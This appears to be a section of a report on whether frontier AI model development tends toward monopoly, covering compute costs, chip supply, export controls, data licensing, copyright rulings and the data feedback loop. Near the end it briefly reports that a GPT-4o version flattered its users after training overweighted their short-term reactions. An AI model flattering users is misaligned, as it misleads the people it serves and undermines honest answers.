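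Some economists expect the number of model developers to fall to one. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) treats a model as a floor under workers' abilities. If skill is measured from 0 to 1, a model with capability 0.70 raises everyone below 0.70 to that level. If a rival gives away a model with capability 0.65, the leader can still win every customer by charging slightly less than 0.05, the value of the difference. He, Yang and Zhao conclude that each developer has a reason to pull slightly ahead, and that competition ends in monopoly.

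The winner in this example earns less than an ordinary monopolist. If skills are spread evenly, it earns only about a quarter of what it could charge without the rival, which may not cover the cost of training. He and colleagues also assume that every customer ranks the models in the same order and that serving another customer costs almost nothing. The demand data do not support a single ranking. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that demand is more spread out than it would be if the most capable model at each price won all the buyers, which suggests that buyers want different things. In early 2025, for example, tmychow found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on OpenRouter for programming, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 led for translation and role-play.

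Narayanan and Kapur compare selling model output to running an airline. Several developers offer similar models, customers can switch easily, and anyone can change prices at will, so they expect the price to fall towards the running cost. They calculate that at a 5% net margin, recovering the projected $4 trillion to $8 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure within five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year.

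They nevertheless expect several developers to remain at the frontier, whereas in Sutton's model only one firm survives when identical products compete on price. Both predictions can hold for a while, because a developer that has already trained its model leaves only when it has to pay to train a replacement. Sheldon makes the same point about overcrowded markets, where firms choose not to replace their plant when it becomes obsolete. An airline can delay this decision for years, but a frontier developer faces it within months.

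### The case against the analogy

The number of serious competitors has been unstable, unlike in a settled oligopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the concentration index at 4,558 in early 2023, when OpenAI had 65% of the market. Three years later OpenAI had 34%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had grown from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The paper now classifies the market as moderately concentrated, but under the thresholds that US antitrust agencies adopted in 2023, an index above 1,800 still counts as highly concentrated. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers offering the best quality for some price rose from two to eight in three years, though the OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic. Sutton's theory allows concentration to fall because it sets only a minimum, and OpenAI's head start may have kept the market above that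 minimum at first. The evidence does not yet show where the minimum is.

Buyers also don't always want the best model, and escalating spending is profitable only if they do. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of programming work halved in nine weeks, but its share of role-play took seven months to halve and its share of translation did not decline. Narayanan and Kapur say open-weight models are good enough for an increasing number of uses. Model developers could therefore keep spending more on programming models while many cheaper suppliers serve everyone else. A few companies would still hold a large part of the market, since programming makes up half of the usage that OpenRouter classifies. OpenRouter's buyers are mostly software developers, who switch unusually easily, so the pattern may be weaker among large companies with long contracts.

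How divided the market remains also depends on whether one line of research improves models for every use. Several laboratories began with a speciality, such as very long documents or software for businesses. tmychow thinks these niches will last only if scaling laws stop holding, because extra compute has so far improved models for most uses at once. In Sutton's terms, progress on one line of research has taken customers from the others, which favours a few big spenders.

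Models are cheaper to imitate than aircraft. Goldstein and Salib argue that fast followers match last year's best model for a small fraction of its development cost, which nobody can do with a jet. They expect this to continue, because performance rises slowly with compute and algorithms keep getting more efficient. In Sutton's equation, a slow return on extra spending corresponds to a high γ, which leaves room for more firms. The slow return would matter less if buyers paid a great deal for small improvements, as programmers seem to.

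Investor funding also complicates the count of developers. In Sutton's model, a firm enters only if it expects to recover its costs in the current market, whereas investors in AI developers are paying for a much larger market that may not arrive. tmychow notes that some venture capital firms have backed five or more laboratories at once, and takes this as a sign that they don't know which will win. If so, some of today's developers exist because of this funding, and their number could fall when it stops. The number could also rise if industry revenue outgrew compute spending, as Anthropic's revenue recently has.

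Software may become the more useful comparison. Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to avoid the thin margins of airlines by selling products that are hard to replace, such as AI agents that work with every team in a company and learn how it operates. A customer would lose that knowledge by switching, so a newcomer might struggle to win that customer even with an equally good and much cheaper model.

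## Compute: chips, data centres and electricity

Of the three inputs, only compute consists of physical plant, so if anything shields a model developer from competition the way buried pipes shield a water company, it should be compute. A large data centre has a building, cooling plant, electrical equipment, a grid connection and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Engineers measure its size by the power it draws. Rough estimates from 2025 are that a one-gigawatt campus, which uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $45 billion and takes one to two years to build, and that a five-gigawatt campus costs $200 billion, including $140 billion for computing hardware.

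Few railways cost as much. But cost is only part of why a water main keeps rivals out. The kind of asset also matters, and data centres get mixed results on the five tests for a physical barrier.

### Data centres under the five tests

A new developer doesn't have to lay lines to its customers. Its data centre sends answers over internet connections that other companies already run, much as a power station uses the existing grid. The delay between London and Tennessee is about a tenth of a second, far less than a model usually takes to write a reply.

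A developer does not need to own the data centre either. The largest AI site in the world is in Tennessee, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit). SpaceX's AI division owns the chips and sells its own models, but its competitor Anthropic also uses the site, as do the coding-software company Cursor and the start-up developer Reflection.

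A data centre's building and grid connection cannot be moved. This is less of a handicap than it is for a railway, because the owner can sell computing to customers on another continent if local demand is weak. The chips, which are most of the cost, can be moved to another site.

How much of the cost is sunk depends on who bears it. For a developer that rents, very little of the cost of the plant is sunk. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual rentals in mid-October, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers from 34 providers. At the lower price, 100,000 H100s for three months would cost about $590 million, and the developer would hand them back at the end. But the developer can't recover the rent if the training run produces a poor model, so training is still a sunk cost.

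An owner of AI chips can recover part of their cost by finding another user. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has signed contracts into 2029 for A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Companies that rent chips can also sublet them. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* think several start-ups committed to more capacity than they could use.

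Chip owners have more trouble recovering their money when many want to sell at once, or when few buyers can use the chip. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, reported in mid-2026, in which a separate company would buy TPUs, the chips Google designs with Broadcom's help, and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' later value to the senior lenders. The lenders would have little need for this guarantee if they were sure they could resell the chips.

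Chips fail the durability test even though few of them break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects the evidence on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. Google's cloud kept one model running for nine years, and Microsoft's kept another for eight. At one American computing centre, engineers replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The large cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over about six years in their accounts, while sceptics think three would be more honest. Zeoli thinks both sides overlook how much of a chip's income comes early in its life.

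Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. Depreciation is about $6,700 a year if the owner spreads that cost over six years, and $13,300 if over three. An H100 rented out around the clock at $2.74 an hour brings in $24,000 a year, from which the owner also pays for power, staff and the building. The choice of depreciation schedule makes a large difference to reported profit, but on either schedule the owner has to replace the chip and server within a decade.

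Old chips quickly become a small part of the total. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, roughly 70% of the capacity in existence is less than a year old. An incumbent's existing chips therefore protect it much less than a century-old network protects a water company, and its claim on next year's chips matters more than the stock it already has.

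Buildings, cooling plant and grid connections last for decades. On the five-gigawatt estimate, an incumbent spends $140 billion to refill its halls with new chips, while a newcomer starting from bare land spends $200 billion. This is the clearest physical advantage an incumbent has, but it applies only when the incumbent stays the same size. To double its campus, it would have to build the extra halls too.

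The last test is whether any chips are going unused. They were busy for most of 2026, but signs of spare capacity appeared in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus, and *GPU现货积压，租金跌超30%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the fall in rents at more than 30%. But in the week to 28 November, rents rose for the H100 and the newer B200 and fell only for the B300, the most expensive Nvidia chip in the comparison, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A few weeks of mixed prices cannot show whether the shortage is over.

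| Asset | Must a rival duplicate it to reach customers? | Tied to a place? | Sunk? | Lasts decades? | Spare capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and grid connection | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Little once the halls are full |
| Chips | No, a rival can rent them | No | Partly | No, under ten years | Little until late 2026 |
| Training run on rented chips | It needs its own run or a published model, but no link to each customer | No | Entirely | No | Yes, the model can be copied |

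### The companies that make the chips

A developer that passes all five tests still needs someone to sell or rent it chips. Making an AI chip takes several steps, and very few companies can perform each one.

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip's circuits, and a manufacturer prints them on silicon wafers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that print with it. Packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory so that data can move between them quickly enough. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of that memory. A shortage at any step holds up the finished product, even if the other steps have spare capacity.

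Competition has increased most in chip design. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs. By the end of 2025, other designers had about a third of the wider market for AI chips. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes Google's and Amazon's chips, which are not GPUs, but developers now use such chips at the frontier. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic runs its work on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic invested for years in the software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. A newcomer can avoid that expense by using one kind of chip, but would then depend on one supplier.

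Rival chip designs do less to relieve shortages at later stages of production. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC for their leading AI chips, and all need the same kind of memory. If packaging capacity is full, an order for one designer's chips displaces another's.

Huawei has a largely separate supply chain in China, but this does not help developers elsewhere. The company put off its foreign sales in September, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

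In George Stigler's sense, this concentration is a barrier to entry for model developers only if established developers get chips sooner or more cheaply. If Nvidia charged every developer the same high price, models would cost more to train and run, and the market might have room for fewer developers, but an incumbent would have no advantage over an equally large newcomer. High prices also attract new supply. Korinek and Vipra expected the profits from scarce chips, together with government subsidies, to encourage investment in capacity, though they noted that the specialised equipment is expensive.

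### Waiting for a connection to the grid

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Grid connection delays and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit how fast developers can build.

AI's three-quarter share of the projected increase is about 386 terawatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant draw of about 44 gigawatts. In a statement on the website of the investment fund GIC, Anthropic announced agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and Broadcom. Together they would equal more than a fifth of those 44 gigawatts, although some of the capacity may come after 2030.

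Grid connections are like a mobile operator's radio frequencies in that the supply in any one area is limited and whoever holds one can keep using it. But a developer that cannot get power in Virginia can look in another state or country, since its customers do not mind where the chips are. It can also put gas turbines beside the building, as Elon Musk's xAI did in Memphis, if it can get the turbines. A power shortage would keep a rich newcomer out altogether only if it affected every suitable place at once. Otherwise the newcomer is delayed, which is expensive in a market where a model's share of sales halves within 12 weeks.

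### Buying capacity years ahead

Developers try to avoid the queue by ordering early. When Anthropic amended its stock-market filing on 2 November 2026, it disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months from the end of September and about half of the total before the end of 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. That is less than the $70.7 billion due, so Anthropic can meet the payments only if sales keep growing or investors provide the difference.

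Conditions or termination rights apply to $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The firmest commitments are the minimum payments that Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers even if the capacity stands idle, which are about $121 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays these minimums only as the suppliers hand over the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic therefore bears the risk of weak demand, and the suppliers bear at least part of the risk of late construction.

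Contracts like these make rented computing power a sunk cost again. In a slump, Anthropic could therefore cut its prices far below what a newcomer needs to charge, as a water company with spare capacity could. The contracts also reserve chips and power that have not been produced yet, so a rival who arrives later will find part of next year's supply already sold.

Buying compute at short notice is expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter on $5 billion of short-term compute, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss was a small fraction of Anthropic's sales, but a newcomer with no long contracts would have to buy all its compute at short notice and would have few sales to cover the cost.

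Long contracts exclude rivals, but they also add computing capacity. A cloud company can borrow against a customer's promise to pay and build a data centre it would otherwise have thought too risky. Part of the capacity Anthropic has reserved would not exist without the reservation. When a developer has ordered too much, its surplus goes back on the market, where newcomers can rent it.

### Suppliers that are also investors

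Much of the money developers spend on compute comes from the companies that sell it to them. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the main agreements. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. Amazon also offers a credit facility that, as Cape Fear Advisors found in its quarterly report, becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers compute.

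These arrangements help some newcomers enter the market. A young company gets chips and the money to pay for them from the same partner, without having to persuade a bank that chips make good collateral. But the partner chooses which young companies to back, and it may be a competitor. Forlini describes the risks that Anthropic lists in its filing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are Anthropic's customers as well as its suppliers, could put the compute needs of their own AI products first, and as suppliers they may learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete.

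Developers have tried to use such ties against one another. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 OpenAI required investors in its funding round, including Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals. The clause did not keep Nvidia, the main chip supplier, from promising money to Anthropic a year later. The three largest cloud companies all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models, so none has them exclusively.

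To depend less on competitors, Anthropic has begun to lease data centres that outside partners will run for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Only a developer that already has enormous revenue can afford such leases.

Under the essential facilities doctrine in European competition law, a dominant company may have to share an asset that rivals cannot do without. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, call compute and data "quasi-essential" instead. A rival can operate without a big company's clusters, but its product will be noticeably worse and less attractive to customers. Rivals can rent compute from dozens of smaller providers, so even this weaker description fits compute only at the largest scale, where there are only a handful of suppliers.

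### Export controls

Chinese developers cannot remove US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China by spending more or waiting. Until recently, however, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. 凤凰网 cites an industry estimate that such rentals could cover up to about a quarter of China's need for AI compute.

A US rule of 19 November 2026 closed most of that route. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises that research firm's work, explains that the rule treats remote access to large blocks of powerful chips as an export. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. Sellers also need licences to ship powerful chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

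Private companies had already begun to tighten access. Ten days before the rule, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that Nvidia required its cloud partners abroad to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. By 26 November, some sellers were refusing to supply any specialist AI cloud that rented capacity to a Chinese company, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Smuggling fills some of the gap. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, and Downing reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

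China's own chips do not yet make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 4% of Nvidia's total compute. They expect large improvements by 2030 but doubt Huawei will catch up, because export controls restrict its most important means of growing.

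The effect shows in the size of data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and Huawei's documents to study one of China's largest AI sites, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, but its computing capacity is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, only about 7% of Colossus 2's. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Because China has abundant energy, as they stress, the scarce input in Inner Mongolia is good chips rather than power.

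According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the new rule by training their models at home and running them abroad. These laboratories have stayed close to the frontier despite the earlier controls, so the rule may slow them without stopping them.

Export controls are a barrier to entry under both of the older definitions. They meet Stigler's because established American developers never had to bear the cost, and Joe Bain's because they make it easier for those developers to charge high prices. The rule may even have helped newcomers in other countries at first. Unsold servers and lower rents appeared in the same weeks that Chinese tenants had to give up capacity or could not take up what they had planned to rent.

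### Does scarce compute favour one developer or several?

Some investors and researchers conclude from these sums that only a few companies can afford the next generation of models. Marty and Warin describe "steep structural barriers to entry". In 2024 Korinek and Vipra noted that simple extrapolation would lead to models costing a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If a gigawatt costs $45 billion and the leading companies move to five and then ten gigawatts, fewer and fewer companies besides the largest technology groups will be able to pay from their own funds.

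Anthropic does not fit this argument well. It began in 2021 with no data centres and has funded its growth largely with outside money. Its filing includes up to $42 billion of possible financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A newcomer can therefore grow without a huge balance sheet if lenders and suppliers expect it to have enough customers, but few newcomers can show that they will. The argument hardly applies to developers below the frontier, who can rent 100,000 chips for three months for less than 2% of the cost of a gigawatt campus.

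The opposite argument is that scarcity protects competition. If the leading developer has no spare chips, it has to turn customers away, limit their use or raise its price, and some customers go to the second or third developer. No company can take the whole market while none has enough compute to serve it. This fits what happened in 2026, when several developers grew quickly at once and the largest of them bought capacity from their competitors.

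It explains why several developers survive, but not why several would be cheaper than one. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and each developer needs 20 of them for research and training. A single developer would have 80 left to serve customers. Two developers would have 60 between them, a quarter less. When compute is scarce, the second developer's research takes up chips that could have been used to serve customers, so duplication sacrifices more than it would if compute were plentiful. One developer doesn't serve everyone because the chips have many owners, who have reasons not to rent them all to the same developer.

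Scarcity could thus keep the market divided while it lasts without changing the cost test for natural monopoly. When supply catches up, the leader can serve the customers it used to turn away, and smaller developers that had relied on those customers would have to compete on quality or price.

### Money, permission and time

The barrier depends on who wants to enter. A start-up with $1 billion can rent enough chips to train a respectable model, but it lacks the money to train on the leaders' scale. A company with $50 billion in cash and no contracts can afford a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, but it must either wait one to two years for a site, a grid connection and chips, behind customers who ordered earlier, or pay a premium for whatever is available sooner. A Chinese developer with the same money would also need an export licence, which it is unlikely to get.

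Compute is not a physical barrier in the way that pipes and tracks are, because developers do not have to build a second network to reach customers. The nearest equivalent is the buildings and grid connections that incumbents already have, which save them perhaps 30% of the cost of a site of the same size. For a well-funded developer outside China, the main obstacle in 2026 was the queue for chips and power. This is a scarce-input barrier, and it can shrink within a few years as factories and power lines open. Finance is likely to be an obstacle for longer, because the leaders raise the cost of keeping up each time they order a larger campus.

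## Data: what can be copied, what can be withheld, and what users add

Training data, unlike chips, is non-rival, and it is cheap to copy. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters a token, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives, and a second copy would cost perhaps a thousand dollars. A newcomer therefore only has to obtain a copy of the data, not build it again, whereas a rival water company would have to lay a second set of pipes.

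Data can be copied, but its owner may refuse to share it, so any barrier that data creates is a barrier of access. Varian (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, objected to the popular comparison of data with oil, because burning oil uses it up, while many firms can use the same data. He thought officials should ask who has access to data and what they may do with it, instead of who owns it. Varian worked for Google, which holds a lot of data that others would like to use, but his point does not depend on his employer.

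Some data is easier to withhold than other data. Anyone can copy an open web page, but the owners of newspapers, books and company records can charge for them or keep them private. Only the firm that runs a service sees how people use it. Developers also make training material themselves, by having models write it or by building tasks for models to practise on.

### Public text that is no longer free

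OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, mostly on text that anyone could download. Narechania and Sitaraman list more than a decade of internet text, fifteen years of Reddit posts, two online collections of books and the English Wikipedia. The non-profit Common Crawl copies much of the web and gives the copies away, so a competitor could have started from similar material.

Website owners became less willing to share their text once they saw what it was worth. Reddit said in April 2023 that it wanted AI companies to pay for its data. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 count in which 79% of US news sites, and about half of the news sites in a sample of ten advanced countries, blocked the crawlers that OpenAI uses to collect text.

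These blocks do not help OpenAI with today's news, because OpenAI is the company they keep out. Its advantage is the older pages it copied while the sites were open. Older text is also cleaner. Abbott and Marar (2025) note in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that AI-written pages make up a growing share of the public web and can make a model worse if it trains on them. A newcomer can fill part of the gap from Common Crawl's archive, which includes pages from long before ChatGPT.

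High-quality public text is also running short. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra expected that developers would soon have trained on nearly all of it. Once every developer has used the same text, it gives none of them an advantage, and data that competitors lack becomes worth paying for.

### Licences and the courts

Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train on its users' posts. That is about 1.5% of what Anthropic spent on research and training in 2025. A dozen licences at that price would cost $720 million a year, or 18% of that spending, and few start-ups could afford them.

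Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, expected licences to favour large developers, because a popular model earns more money, its owner can buy more exclusive data, and the improved model attracts more users. Abbott and Marar reply that data owners gain from selling to small developers as well as large ones, and that brokers and producers of synthetic data have entered the market. They regard the price of data as an ordinary capital cost, which investors will cover for a promising firm. By March 2024, the Canadian developer Cohere had raised $435 million and the French developer Mistral $553 million.

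Their reply works better for owners whose business is selling data than for owners who compete with the buyer. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that dominant technology companies use data to extend their power across search, advertising, social platforms and cloud services, and that officials miss the harm when they examine one market at a time. Narechania and Sitaraman give two examples from Google, which arranged to train medical systems on patient records from the Ascension hospital group and paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, partly to get health data. A newcomer cannot collect records like these from the open web.

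Yet owning such data did not make Google the leader in AI chatbots. Abbott and Marar report that in January 2025 ChatGPT had 59.5% of the market and Google's Gemini 13.5%, although OpenAI had no search engine or email service to supply data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Google's ability to put the app on phones may explain that growth just as well as its data does.

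A developer needs a licence to train on a work only if copyright law does not already allow it. In the United States this depends on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) summarises the main decisions. Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025, although one of them wrote that copying works for training without permission will often be illegal. The other ruled that fair use covered Anthropic's training and its scanning of books it had bought, but not its library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

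In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, an established competitor. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling leaves open whether companies can train generative models on copyrighted text without permission. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

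### Does a newcomer pay for data that incumbents got free?

By George Stigler's definition, data is a barrier to entry if newcomers have to bear a cost for it that established developers did not. Whether they do depends on the kind of data.

| Data | What established developers paid | What a newcomer pays now | Barrier in Stigler's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages still open or in public archives | Collecting and cleaning | The same | No |
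| Older pages that sites have since closed | Collecting and cleaning | A licence fee as well | Yes |
| New posts and articles on closed sites | A licence fee | A licence fee | No |
| Books | The purchase price, or a settlement for pirated copies | The purchase price | No, while courts allow training on purchased copies |
| A platform's private records | The cost of running the platform | Often not for sale | Yes, for everyone but the platform |

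For books, the incumbent may have paid more than a newcomer would. Anthropic's settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. A newcomer that bought and scanned one printed copy of each, for perhaps $30 a title, would spend $15 million, a hundredth as much.

The older closed pages are a real barrier, but probably not a high one. Many of them survive in archives, and a newcomer can also start from an open-weight model that another company has already trained on them. Incumbents avoid the licence fee only on these older pages, because they have to pay it for everything the same sites publish from now on.

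Legal uncertainty is harder on newcomers than the fees are. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was less than 9% of its revenue in a single quarter of 2026, whereas a claim of that size would bankrupt most start-ups. Even a smaller lawsuit can put a start-up out of business. ROSS stopped operating in 2021 because it could not raise money while Westlaw's owner was suing it, more than five years before the appeals court ruled. An established developer can pay its lawyers from revenue until the courts settle the law. Under Stigler's definition, this difference is not a barrier to entry, because both firms face the same law.

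### The data feedback loop

Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, can be direct or indirect. Telephones have a direct network effect, because each new subscriber is another person to call. A network of n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 people can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190. Operating systems have an indirect network effect, because users want a system with many programs and programmers want one with many users.

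Chatbot users are not trying to reach one another, so neither effect applies directly. The data feedback loop works through the developer, who trains on users' questions, corrections and ratings, which show where the model fails. The better model then attracts more users. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania argued that the first application on the market gets recent and relevant customer data before any competitor does, and that its lead may become insurmountable as each improvement brings more queries and more data. The survey *AI and the Economy* (2026) still presents the loop as a reason why a few firms may capture most of a market.

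The loop also affects whether machine learning is a natural monopoly, because a firm that serves everyone can train its model on what it learns from all users, while two firms that split the market evenly each learn from only half. Goldstein and Salib, who reject the natural-monopoly conclusion, give the argument for it as follows: one model may serve the whole market better than two, much as one railway may serve it more cheaply. But the advantage comes from pooling data, which is non-rival, so two firms that shared their records could both learn from everyone. Users' privacy and the leader's self-interest are obstacles to such sharing, but it is physically possible, whereas no agreement between two water companies could turn two sets of pipes into one.

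Varian classifies the loop as learning by doing, not as a network effect. In learning by doing, a firm's costs fall or its quality improves as it gains experience. This takes deliberate effort and investment, so a company gains nothing from data it collects but doesn't use. In his experience, firms lacked people who could analyse data more often than they lacked data.

The leader still has an advantage under the new label. Varian's rule of thumb is that unit costs fall by 10% to 25% each time output doubles. At 20%, a firm with eight times its rival's experience would have about half the rival's unit costs. If costs kept falling at this rate without limit, Narechania's conclusion would follow whatever economists called the effect. How quickly additional data stops helping matters more than the label.

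### How quickly the returns diminish

Varian gives two examples from image recognition. On a Stanford collection of dog photographs, a program identified breeds more accurately as its training set grew, but each addition helped less than the last. In the ImageNet competition, error rates fell for years although the number of training images stayed the same, so the improvement came from better algorithms, hardware and skill.

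Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's private sales records to study how the accuracy of its demand forecasts depended on the number of products in a category and the length of each product's sales history. Statistical theory predicts errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N products and 1/√T for T periods, so halving either part of the error takes four times as much data. Longer histories improved the forecasts, with diminishing gains, but extra products made almost no difference in most categories. The forecasts also improved over the years for reasons other than the quantity of data, which suggests that better models were responsible.

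This evidence is old and concerns retail forecasting, while language models learn from far more varied material. Still, the square-root rule shows how a follower can narrow a gap in quality without narrowing the gap in data. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong however much user data it has, and a further 20%/√n are wrong for lack of data, where n is the number of user sessions it has learned from, in millions. Suppose also that the leader always has ten times as many sessions as the follower.

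| Follower's sessions | Leader's sessions | Follower's error rate | Leader's error rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 25.0% | 11.3% | 13.7 |
| 10 million | 100 million | 11.3% | 7.0% | 4.3 |
| 100 million | 1 billion | 7.0% | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 5.6% | 5.2% | 0.4 |

The gap shrinks by about two thirds from each row to the next. The same amount of new data also helps the follower more than the leader. In the first row, another million sessions would cut the follower's error rate from 25% to 19%, but the leader's only from 11.3% to 11.0%.

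Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that whether market power arises and lasts depends heavily on whether firms can trade data. In the example, the leader's records are worth far more to the follower than the next million sessions are to the leader, so a sale could benefit both. But it would also strengthen a competitor, so the leader may refuse any price the follower can pay.

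A lagging firm can also use the loop to catch up without buying anything. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a popular retelling of the survey that Gans had the Claude model write, compares the loop to a study group that helps a poorly equipped student overtake richer classmates. The firm must first find some users. According to Varian, Google had no data when it started on speech recognition, so it offered a telephone directory that people could search by voice. It learned from millions of requests and from the numbers people then chose to call.

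The numerical example leaves out several things that favour the leader. Small gaps in error rates matter more on long jobs. If a job takes twenty steps and a single mistake spoils it, the error rates in the third row mean that the follower completes 23% of jobs and the leader 31%. The example also fixes the ratio of users at ten to one, but in a strong feedback loop users would keep moving to the better model and the ratio would widen.

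The returns to user data also start over with each unusual subject. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022) kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of user data. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. The remaining differences came from less popular searches, where a small engine has few past users to learn from. A chatbot with a billion users will likewise have received odd questions that a smaller competitor has not.

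Better algorithms might make large collections of data more valuable. *Is It AI or Data That Drives Market Power?* (Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which raw data does a firm little good, or even harm, unless its AI is capable enough to learn from it. In the model, advances in AI therefore help data-rich firms most. Access to already processed data reduces this advantage by letting firms with weaker AI compete.

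### Practice problems in place of users

Goldstein and Salib go further than Varian, arguing that returns to user data are diminishing and probably become negative. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, after giving too much weight in training to their short-term reactions. More importantly, Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is now almost irrelevant to progress, because developers improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

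Narechania and Sitaraman had named reinforcement learning as a reason to expect a strong feedback loop. The two pairs of scholars reach opposite conclusions partly because the reward in reinforcement learning can come from customers or from tests the developer sets. A music service can learn which songs to recommend from the ones its listeners skip. A developer that wants a model to write better code can give it a software project with a fault and tests that pass only when the fault is fixed. The developer can run millions of these attempts before it has a single customer.

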